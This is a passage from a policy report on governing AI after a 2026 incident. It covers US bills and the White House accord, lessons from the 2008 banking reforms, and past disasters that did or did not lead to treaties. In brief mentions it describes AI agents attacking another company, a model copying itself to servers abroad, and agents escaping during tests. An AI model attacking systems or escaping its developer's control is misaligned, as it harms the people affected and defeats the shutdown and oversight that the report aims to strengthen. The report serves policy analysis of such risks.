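Sunset clauses may also end safety rules more often than government powers. A renewal vote normally comes years after the incident, when few voters are paying attention. Security agencies will still be there to argue for keeping a surveillance power, but a costly duty on AI companies may have no comparable defender, and the companies can wait for it to expire. It would therefore make sense to put short expiry dates on powers to seize or shut down systems, while keeping reporting duties in force and reviewing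 them regularly.

### The American response since July 2026

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, American politicians already had a draft law and several states had acted. By early December, Congress had passed none of the main safety bills, and the White House's best-known response was voluntary.

| Measure | Legal force | What existed before the July attack | Position in early December 2026 |
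|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, 29 September | None | A voluntary review process under a June executive order | Six companies have signed and are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | None: it can only advise | No published plan | Report due around 1 February 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Binding if passed | A draft of 4 June | Its Democratic author is rewriting it |
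| AI Kill Switch Act | Binding if passed | No published draft known | In the House since 23 July, without a vote |
| Anthropic's proposed bill | None: a company's suggestion to Congress | The company's June policy framework | The company said it would revise it after the October leak |
| Californian and New York frontier laws | Binding | Both governors signed in 2025 | California's is in force and New York's starts in January 2027 |
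| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) probe | It can lead to orders against particular companies | It reportedly began before OpenAI's disclosure | No published findings known |

The Accord could be agreed within ten weeks of OpenAI's admission partly because it is a page long and commits the companies to little. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its wording allows for later legislation. The leaders of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the White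 House appears to have changed direction since its June executive order on reviewing new models. The risk, which Kingdon would recognise, is that officials now regard the problem as solved.

The Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and how the government should respond. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the Force's charter leaves managing those risks mainly to the industry and calls for improvements under existing legal powers. The White House can extend the Force or transfer its work to an agency, so it could become permanent without a vote in Congress. One vice chair is Andrew Ferguson, who runs the FTC. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that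 the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Kingdon's waiting proposal. On 4 June, five weeks before the attack, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had that day released the 269-page draft behind the act. They introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend even a company's internal use of a model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

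Having a draft ready did not ensure quick passage, though. The original package might have gone to eight House committees as a single bill, so its drafters split it up. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven pieces cleared the science committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte was still hoping for a November hearing on the frontier bill.

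The main obstacle is pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, and Congress could have extended the ban. Here the sunset clause limits a restriction on regulators, and critics think even three years is too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said in a debate that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, answered that companies need one standard across 50 states and that conflicting laws hurt small firms most.

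On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise that would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, and she might go ahead without him. Her version would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

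All unpassed bills die when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They will still need four votes from other senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they will need 11 such votes and about 30 House Republicans. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus among Democrats on which ideas should go into a final law. The proposals range from incident reporting to Bernie Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees.

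Attention has lasted longer than the hypothetical 18-week window, which would have closed on 24 November if it had opened with OpenAI's admission. Companies disclosed more incidents in September, and in one exit poll from the midterm elections that followed, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Nat Purser, who lobbies for compulsory audits, told Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because new state laws put pressure on Congress to act.

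State laws are the most substantial binding rules in the table, and they did not result from the July attack. They have survived federal opposition so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The original FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

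Washington moved much faster on another AI problem that autumn. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials suspected Chinese espionage around a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. Within 18 days the Commerce Department issued a binding interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Leaders of both parties in the House then backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Washington could act quickly because the department already had the legal power, some of the restrictions were already in bills before Congress, and both parties saw China as the threat. But these rules only limit what a rival can build, so an American model could still escape its developer as easily as before.

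## Financial reform after 2008

The response to the 2008 financial crisis is probably the best modern example of emergency measures leading to lasting rules that competing countries accepted. Governments improvised for a few weeks, then negotiated for about two years. Large banks still operate under the resulting rules, although American legislators and regulators have been loosening some of them since 2018.

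### From Lehman Brothers to Basel III

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank with more than $600 billion in debts, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Banks largely stopped lending to each other because none knew which would fail next. On 16 September the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. A law from the 1930s let it lend to almost any business in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed also supplied dollars to foreign central banks, which lent them on to their own banks. By December the loans to foreign central banks came to more than $500 billion.

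Governments began issuing guarantees within days. The US Treasury promised on 19 September to protect savings in money market funds. Ireland guaranteed the debts of its main banks on 30 September, and several European governments then made their own promises to stop savers from moving their money. In October the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, guaranteed much of the banks' new borrowing.

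The government needed approval from Congress to spend larger sums. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected its request for $700 billion, and American share prices fell by almost 9% that day. Congress passed a revised version, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), on 3 October. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage investments, but on 14 October it announced that it would buy shares in banks instead, starting with $125 billion for nine large ones.

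| Step | Date | Months after Lehman's failure |
|---|---|---|
| First emergency loans and guarantees | September 2008 | Less than 1 |
| TARP | 3 October 2008 | Less than 1 |
| First summit of G20 leaders, in Washington | 14–15 November 2008 | 2 |
| Financial Stability Board, agreed at the London summit | 2 April 2009 | 6½ |
| Dodd-Frank Act | 21 July 2010 | 22 |
| Basel III | 16 December 2010 | 27 |
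| Last part of Basel III agreed | December 2017 | 111 |
| American version of that last part | Not final in early December 2026 | More than 218 |

The G20 is a group of large economies whose finance ministers had met since 1999 and whose presidents and prime ministers began meeting in 2008. At the 2009 London summit, these leaders turned an existing forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which watches for dangers to the financial system and coordinates national regulators but has no power to compel anyone.

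The Dodd-Frank Act put large American banks under stricter supervision and gave the government a way to wind down a failing financial company. It left much of the detail to regulators, who had to write nearly 400 rules. Five years later they had finished fewer than two-thirds of them.

Basel III is an international standard for how much capital banks must have. Central bankers and supervisors wrote it in the Basel Committee. It has legal force in a country only after that country puts it into law. Banks had from 2013 to 2019 to comply with most of it.

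### How the rules work

A bank makes loans partly with its shareholders' money, called capital, and partly with deposits and other borrowing. Losses reduce the capital first. If a bank has lent $100 and $5 of that came from shareholders, a loss of $6 leaves it unable to repay its depositors and other lenders in full.

Regulators express the requirement as a ratio of common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital to risk-weighted assets. CET1 capital is mostly ordinary shares and profits that the bank has kept. Risk weighting makes riskier assets count for more. A $100 loan to a company usually counts as $100, a $100 ordinary American mortgage often counts as $50, and a $100 US government bond counts as $0.

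A large American bank's required capital ratio is the sum of three percentages. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists them as a minimum of 4.5% for every bank, a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5%, and a surcharge of at least 1% for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system. In October 2024, Bank of America's requirement was 10.7%, the sum of 4.5%, 3.2% and 3.0%. Ally Financial, a much smaller lender that has no surcharge, needed 7.1%.

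Suppose a bank has the same 10.7% capital requirement as Bank of America and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets. It needs $107 billion of CET1 capital. If it has $115 billion and loses $20 billion, its ratio drops to 9.5%. That is still more than twice the 4.5% minimum, so the bank stays open and keeps lending. But because the ratio is below 10.7%, the bank automatically faces limits on dividends and executive bonuses, as Hello Banker's *US Federal Reserve Board announces final individual capital requirements for large banks* (2025) explains.

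A bank's surcharge depends on its size, its complexity, its ties to other banks, how much business it does abroad and how hard it would be to replace. A bank can lower its surcharge by becoming smaller or simpler.

The stress capital buffer depends partly on an annual test in which the Fed invents a severe recession and calculates what each bank would lose. In the results published in June, the banks' hypothetical losses totaled more than $708 billion, and their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points (Federal Reserve, 2026). The results would normally have changed each bank's buffer, but the Fed left the buffers alone while it redesigned the test, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026).

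Large banks also have to write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how they could go bankrupt without destabilizing the rest of the financial system. In 2016 American regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks as not credible and required the banks to fix them.

### Why competing countries agreed

The major economies suffered similar enough harm that none treated the crisis as a rival's problem. American, British, German, Belgian and Dutch banks all needed rescuing within a few weeks of each other. China's banks escaped most of the damage, but the country's exports in February 2009 were about a quarter lower than a year earlier.

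Officials also agreed on roughly what had gone wrong. Banks had too little capital and depended on short-term loans that lenders could withdraw overnight. Supervisors had been arguing about how to measure capital since before the first Basel standard in 1988, so they had a common vocabulary.

They also had places to meet, which are the "existing pathways" on Wilkinson and colleagues' checklist. All the main institutions used in 2008 came out of earlier crises. The Basel Committee dates from 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed, and the G20 and the FSB's predecessor both followed the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. The 27 months from Lehman's collapse to Basel III therefore came after more than thirty years of preparation.

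Finally, a few central bankers and finance ministers could make most of the decisions. They knew each other and could agree on a standard without first getting twenty parliaments to approve it.

Self-interest also helped governments agree. A bank with less capital can often lend more cheaply, so each government wanted foreign banks to meet the same minimum as its own banks. They still argued over how high the minimum should be. The United States, Britain and Switzerland generally wanted higher requirements, while Germany worried about its weaker regional banks. The long phase-in was part of the compromise.

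Most countries were not represented in these talks. Before 2009 the Basel Committee had members from 13 countries, nearly all rich. It expanded that year to 27 jurisdictions, including China, India and Brazil, but South Africa was the only African member. Many countries outside the committee later adopted its standards because foreign investors and lenders expected them to. In 2011 the committee relaxed some trade finance rules that could have made it harder for low-income countries to pay for imports.

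### How the rules weakened

In May 2018, Congress raised the threshold for automatic strict supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, with votes from both parties. The Fed could still apply tougher rules to banks with more than $100 billion, but in 2019 it relaxed many of those rules.

Silicon Valley Bank, which had grown to about $210 billion in assets, was one of the banks that benefited. It had put depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion, so regulators closed it on 10 March, according to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. Two other large American banks, Signature and First Republic, failed within two months.

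The Fed's own 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse blamed poor management, slow supervisors and, in part, the looser rules. By September 2026 the Fed had published only preliminary findings from a second review, by the consultancy Starling. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the reviewers had found that the 2018 changes did not cause the supervisors' delays, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to "rewrite history". She had earlier objected to Starling's links with Randal Quarles, who ran the Fed's supervision when it relaxed the rules. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee pointed out that Bowman had voted for the loosening.

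Even if Starling is right about the delays, looser rules may have left SVB weaker. The Fed's 2023 review estimated that under the old rules the bank would have been about 17% short of the easily sold assets it needed in February 2023. It would have had to buy more of them or shrink. Doing so might not have saved it, because few banks could pay out $140 billion in two days.

The two reviews agree that supervisors acted far too late, as the economist Amit Seru notes in *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتحسين الرقابة على المصارف*. Bowman said in a speech that SVB had received 54 formal demands for improvement since 2019, none of which dealt with its central problems (The Ritz Herald, *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*). Seru thinks the incentives were wrong. A supervisor who acts and turns out to be mistaken is personally blamed, but one who waits may find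 that the problem goes away or that nobody remembers who was responsible.

The last part of Basel III, which bankers call the endgame, shows how much a rule can change when it is delayed. The Fed's 2023 draft would have raised capital requirements by about 16% for the affected banks, and a 2024 plan would have raised them by 9% for the largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). After a long campaign by the banks, regulators proposed a package in March 2026 that would lower requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks and by 7.8% for small ones. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that the Fed's board backed it six to one. For the bank in the example, the 2023 draft would have raised required capital by about $17 billion, while the 2026 package would cut it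 by about $5 billion.

Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to adopt the final rules before the end of the year. The banks were still asking for changes. One dispute, which few voters will ever hear about, is over unused credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that the banks objected to holding capital against these lines. Regulators doubt that banks would cancel them in a crisis.

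The Fed also changed its stress test rules in September 2026. Under the new rules, it will ask the public each year to comment on the test's scenarios and on major changes to its models, and from 2028 it will average two years' results. Michael Barr, the Fed governor who had led the 2023 proposal, voted against the rules and said they would significantly weaken the test, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reported that banking groups dropped a lawsuit over the tests in December.

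There is a reasonable case for some of this loosening. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* points out that capital is a relatively expensive way for banks to fund themselves, so lower requirements could lead to more lending, though they also make failure more likely. High requirements can also push lending towards companies that bank supervisors do not watch. One part of the March package would tighten the current rules by requiring some large banks to count unrealised losses on certain bonds, the kind of loss that ruined SVB.

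The core of the settlement has lasted. Large American banks have more than twice as much capital, relative to risk-weighted assets, as they had in early 2009. The parts that Congress and regulators adopted while people were still angry have held up better than the endgame, which was left until 2017. Britain and the European Union have also postponed parts of their own versions, partly to see what the United States would do.

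### How well the comparison fits AI

Even before 2008, bank supervisors could read confidential accounts, order a bank to stop a risky practice and, in the end, help close it. Most national AI institutes have to rely on developers' cooperation, and the embedded evaluators that companies promised in September 2026 would be there by invitation. Even with legal access, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not act in time. An evaluator deciding whether to interrupt a training run worth billions of dollars would face the same temptation to wait. Seru suggests using AI to flag worsening risks at banks and requiring supervisors to explain in writing if they choose not to act. A similar rule could work at AI companies.

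Bank regulators could also measure the problem in money. Accountants in different countries disagreed about details, but they could still compare two banks. Nobody has a similar unit for the danger of an AI model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That threshold measures the computing used in training, which is a poor guide to what the model can do or who depends on it.

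A central bank can end a panic by lending. Depositors often run because they expect others to run, so a credible promise of cash may be enough to stop them. No institution could end an AI incident this way, because reassurance would not recover, for example, a model that had copied itself to servers abroad.

In October 2008 the banks needed governments more than governments needed any one bank, so the banks found it hard to refuse public shareholdings and, later, stricter rules. The developer responsible for an AI blackout might have plenty of cash, and its government might rely on its models for defence. The developer could also warn that strict limits would help China. Few people in 2008 thought that letting banks hold little capital would give their country a military advantage. This last difference may be the most serious, because governments would have less self-interest in common rules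 than they did after 2008.

### Which tools could transfer

**Tiered duties.** American regulators divide banks with more than $100 billion in assets into four categories by size and systemic importance, with the eight global systemically important banks in the top category. AI regulators could similarly sort models by how many hospitals, banks and power companies depend on them, how quickly those users could switch to another model, and what the models' agents can control. The developer of a modest model used in every hospital might then face stricter duties than the developer of a more powerful model with few users. The threshold would attract lobbying, as the bank threshold did in 2018. Bank regulators worry that inflation pushes more small banks above fixed dollar limits. A fixed limit on training compute could likewise cover too many models over time, and it could also miss dangerous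 ones, because better methods let developers build them with less compute.

A regulator could run stress tests on AI developers, as the Fed does on banks. It could give each developer the same emergency, such as stolen weights or an agent that escapes during a test, and measure how many hours the developer takes to notice, find every copy and shut them down. As with bank capital, a bad result should have an automatic consequence, perhaps a limit on where the company can deploy the model until it passes. The scenarios would need to change often and stay partly secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them in advance. The test could also examine the wrong danger. The Fed's main scenario in 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, but Silicon Valley Bank failed because they rose.

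Withdrawal plans may be the most useful tool to copy, and a single country could start with them. A developer would set out in advance how to switch off a model without cutting off a hospital in the middle of an operation. The plan would list critical customers, a backup supplier for each, the location of every copy of the weights, and who may order the shutdown. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend investment in shutdown protocols and "circuit breakers". Such a plan might have given the government a narrower option in June 2026 than an order that took Anthropic's models away from every user. Plans can still fail. Swiss authorities had prepared one for Credit Suisse, but when the bank nearly collapsed in March 2023, they arranged a sale to its rival UBS instead. Regulators should make developers rehearse their plans with real customers.

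Capital requirements would work poorly for AI developers. A bank's capital absorbs its losses because the losses are financial. It would be worth requiring developers to set money aside to compensate victims, but no reserve can undo a pandemic or recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Deposit insurance has the same limitation.

An AI equivalent of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) is easier to imagine. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on it. Governments could create one quickly, since it would not need a treaty or powers of its own. The FSB can work without such powers because its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators that can enforce its standards at home. An AI board made up of today's safety institutes could agree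 on a standard, but most of its members would then have to ask someone else to enforce it.

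## Which disasters led to treaties

Governments reached lasting agreements after the 2008 financial crisis, but the results after six other well-known shocks were mixed. Chernobyl and the discovery of the ozone hole each led to binding treaties within two and a half years. COVID-19 led to a pandemic agreement that no country can sign yet. Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the WannaCry cyberattack led to no new treaty.

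| Shock | What happened and who suffered | Did people agree on the cause? | Did a competent body exist? | Was a solution ready? | What governments agreed, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Partial reactor meltdown. Little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 Americans left home for a time | Yes | Yes | Yes, at home: better training and emergency plans | No treaty. Voluntary international plant reviews from 1982 |
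| Ozone hole, reported May 1985 | Severe ozone loss over Antarctica, with a long-term threat of skin cancer worldwide | Scientists had a strong suspect but no proof | Yes | Partly: a framework treaty existed and substitutes looked feasible | Montreal Protocol, with binding cuts, after 28 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Reactor explosion. 31 early deaths, mass evacuation, fallout across Europe | On the source, yes. On why it exploded, only partly | Yes | Yes: guidelines from 1984 | Two binding conventions after 5 months |
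| Fukushima, March 2011 | Three meltdowns after a tsunami. More than 150,000 people left home, nearly all the harm in Japan | Broadly, yes | Yes | Yes: a draft rule on older reactors | Non-binding action plan after 6 months, non-binding declaration after 47 |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Malicious software locked computers in about 100 countries | Western governments blamed North Korea after 7 months | No, only a UN discussion group | Partly: a software fix, but no widely supported treaty text | No treaty |
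| COVID-19, from late 2019 | More than 7 million officially recorded deaths | No | Yes, but a weak one | Partly: health regulations, but no accepted way to share vaccines | Amended regulations in 2024, pandemic agreement in May 2025, annex unfinished |

The Three Mile Island accident alarmed people in many countries. The French and Dutch governments sent observers, and Germans held protests. But the accident harmed nobody abroad, and it exposed faults in American training and regulation that the US government could correct by itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, began offering safety reviews to governments that asked for them.

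### Chernobyl, from concealment to convention

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on Saturday 26 April 1986. Soviet officials evacuated the nearest town the next afternoon but told neither the wider public nor other countries. On Monday morning a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Managers first suspected their own reactor and sent staff home. Other Swedish stations also detected raised radiation, and the wind direction and the mix of radioactive substances pointed to a Soviet reactor. Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow whether there had been an accident, and Soviet officials denied it. That evening Soviet television broadcast a statement about the accident that was a few sentences long.

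Moscow could not keep Chernobyl secret because fallout crosses borders, and any country with the right instruments can examine it without permission. An AI agent's logs stay with the developer or the operator, so if a country hid an AI incident, its neighbours might have no equivalent of the radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark plant.

Within ten days of the Chernobyl explosion, the leaders of the main Western economies called for a convention on reporting accidents. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international warning system in mid-May, and the IAEA's governing board ordered a draft on 21 May. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on two draft conventions by consensus. A Dutch ambassador chaired the group, with deputies from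 Egypt, Brazil and East Germany. The agency's members adopted both conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

The IAEA was probably the only body that could have arranged this so quickly. The Soviet Union was already a member and might have stayed away from a conference called by Western governments. The agency also had lawyers and nuclear engineers who had worked on the subject before. The main treaty drew on reporting guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1984 and the Soviet Union had helped write, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

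The Convention on Early Notification requires a government to tell the IAEA and affected countries about an accident "forthwith" if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, has crossed or could cross a border, and could affect safety in another country. The government must then supply details such as the time and place, the assumed cause, the weather and any protective measures. It may ask recipients to keep information confidential. Each country must name a contact point, and a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice unless a party has opted out.

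The other convention concerns emergency help. IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* describes a framework in which each state decides whether it can assist and on what terms. Neither convention limits how anyone builds or runs a reactor or provides compensation for neighbours. West European governments estimated their losses, mainly from contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars, which the Soviet government refused to pay.

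Some delegations wanted a broader treaty. The Netherlands asked countries to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, even if no contamination seemed likely to cross a border. Other delegations wanted the treaty to cover nuclear weapons. The conference passed such proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Hans Blix, who ran the agency, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today."

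Even the duty to notify might not have changed much had it existed in April 1986. The head of the Soviet delegation, Boris Shcherbina, blamed the delay in reporting on a failure to understand how large the accident was and that contamination would leave the country. A government that makes that mistake, or claims to have made it, has no duty to report under the convention. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which most outside scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source and sent no notification. Because the levels in Europe were harmless, Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply.

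The treaty has lasted, though. OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

Soviet engineers made most of the improvements to the reactors themselves. The day before the treaties were adopted, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that an IAEA panel endorsed the aim of these changes but could not confirm that they achieved it. The plant's last working reactor ran until 2000. A Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, but it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no penalties.

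The computer scientist Stuart Russell expects that people would say "shut it down" after a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn*. Some countries reacted that way to Chernobyl, and Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987. But the officials who negotiated the agreements in Vienna were mostly trying to save the industry. The Los Angeles Times reported that delegates stressed how much the agreements would help restore public confidence in nuclear energy. That aim gave them a strong reason to agree on something quickly, but little reason to accept terms that would close plants.

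### Fukushima and the price of old reactors

The Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. In September 2011, six months after the meltdowns, IAEA members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later tried and failed to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that standards for new plants would also apply to old ones, as World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* describes.

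The convention's members discussed the amendment in February 2015 and concluded that they could not reach consensus, according to IAEA (2015). They instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which has the same objective but is not legally binding. The United States and Russia had both opposed the Swiss amendment, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* reports one American official's argument that ratifying an amendment would have distracted from getting every country to join the existing treaty. Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, thought many countries feared the cost of refitting old plants.

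The harm from Fukushima stayed mostly in Japan, which probably made a treaty seem less urgent elsewhere. Governments had also already accepted the inexpensive duties, to warn other countries and consider helping them, after Chernobyl in 1986. The remaining proposal was far more expensive and would have cost their own power companies money.

### The ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol imposed costs on the countries that joined it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers fought regulation for years. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.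 In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal that industrial countries would roughly halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

Scientists announced the decisive aircraft measurements linking CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole about two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, although people often tell the story as if the proof came first. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates set the hole aside because nobody had yet established what caused it. They relied on the older theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer.

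Under the Montreal Protocol, governments could act on incomplete evidence because they could tighten the limits later, and from 1990 they did. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join. Few companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, had endorsed international limits in 1986 because it thought it could develop substitutes. American industry already faced some domestic restrictions by then, so it had reason to want the same rules for foreign competitors. Production and use of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by about 98% since 1990.

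### WannaCry and COVID-19

WannaCry cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world perhaps $8 billion, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. The attackers used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and an independent researcher stopped the spread within a day by buying an internet domain name. Because the emergency ended so soon, there was little pressure to negotiate.

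Governments were already negotiating about such attacks. A UN group of experts on state behaviour in cyberspace was close to finishing its work, but it broke up in June 2017, a month after WannaCry, because its members could not agree on how international law applied online. It produced no agreed report. Western governments formally blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December. The attack had relied on a hacking tool stolen from America's National Security Agency, so a treaty banning such tools would have restricted the accusers too. Wilkinson and colleagues credit WannaCry with clarifying that hospitals are off limits. That is a modest gain, since in 2015 a UN group had already endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure.

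COVID-19 did far more harm than the other five shocks combined. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one by consensus on 20 May 2025. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Russia, Italy and Iran, according to the research institute IISD. The United States had left the talks.

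The WHO Pandemic Agreement has no legal force yet. It still lacks an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and the vaccines that result. The agreement opens for signature only after governments adopt the annex, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office. It then needs 60 ratifications, according to Think Global Health. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the members again promised to finish the annex, this time by May 2027.

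KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains the deadlock well, though its headline is wrong to say the treaty is signed. Poorer countries have shared data before and had to wait for vaccines, so some want pathogen data kept in a database open only to users who first sign a contract promising to share what they develop. Rich countries have accepted that 20% of vaccines made in a pandemic emergency would go to the WHO, but they oppose conditions on the data because these would slow research. One compromise would let anyone use the data and require a contract only when a company wants to sell a product. Sangeeta Shashikant, a legal adviser to the campaign group Third World Network, objects that a company could refuse to sign by then.

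Meanwhile, the United States is making deals with individual countries, trading health aid for pathogen data. Each deal reduces that country's need for the common system.

COVID-19 led to some binding rules. In 2024 the WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, which already required them to report dangerous outbreaks, and added a higher level of alert for pandemics. The changes took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States. Changing existing regulations was much easier than completing a new treaty.

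### Five conditions, and where they fail

People who look for lessons about AI in these cases tend to identify five conditions for an international agreement: a capable institution already exists and rivals trust it enough to meet there; the evidence clearly shows who or what caused the harm; the harm crosses borders; the main governments' interests align; and somebody has a workable solution ready.

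Chernobyl meets all five, if knowing the source counts as knowing the cause. Soviet experts told the IAEA in August 1986 that the operators were mainly at fault, and the agency's advisers largely agreed. In 1992 the advisers revised this account and put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. The mistake did not matter to the treaties, because a duty to warn neighbours is useful whatever causes the accident, but a treaty on reactor design would have needed the right explanation.

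The four conditions are less reliable at separating the other cases that led to treaties from those that did not. The IAEA was available after all three nuclear accidents, but only Chernobyl led to a treaty. No treaty followed Fukushima, although the source of the radiation was undisputed and Switzerland had a text ready. COVID-19 harmed every country, and its origin was still in dispute when governments adopted the pandemic agreement. The ozone negotiators reached agreement without proof of what had caused the hole. Any one of the conditions, used alone, would therefore predict some outcomes wrongly.

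Political alignment best distinguishes the disasters that led to treaties from those that didn't, but this explanation is nearly circular, because the clearest sign that governments' interests align is that they sign an agreement. In 1984, an analyst could easily have counted President Reagan's administration as an opponent of a strong ozone treaty because it disliked regulation, yet it went on to push for one.

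It may be more useful to ask how much a proposed agreement would burden the countries whose support it needs, which an analyst can estimate before the talks begin. The 1986 conventions required very little and passed quickly. The Swiss amendment and the pathogen annex required more and ran into trouble. The Montreal Protocol is an exception, and it probably succeeded in large part because substitutes were in prospect and countries that stayed outside faced a penalty. This is also an explanation after the fact, but it suggests something to check in the next case.

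### Six famous cases

Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can show at most six of those combinations. That is too few to tell whether a condition matters by itself or only together with another.

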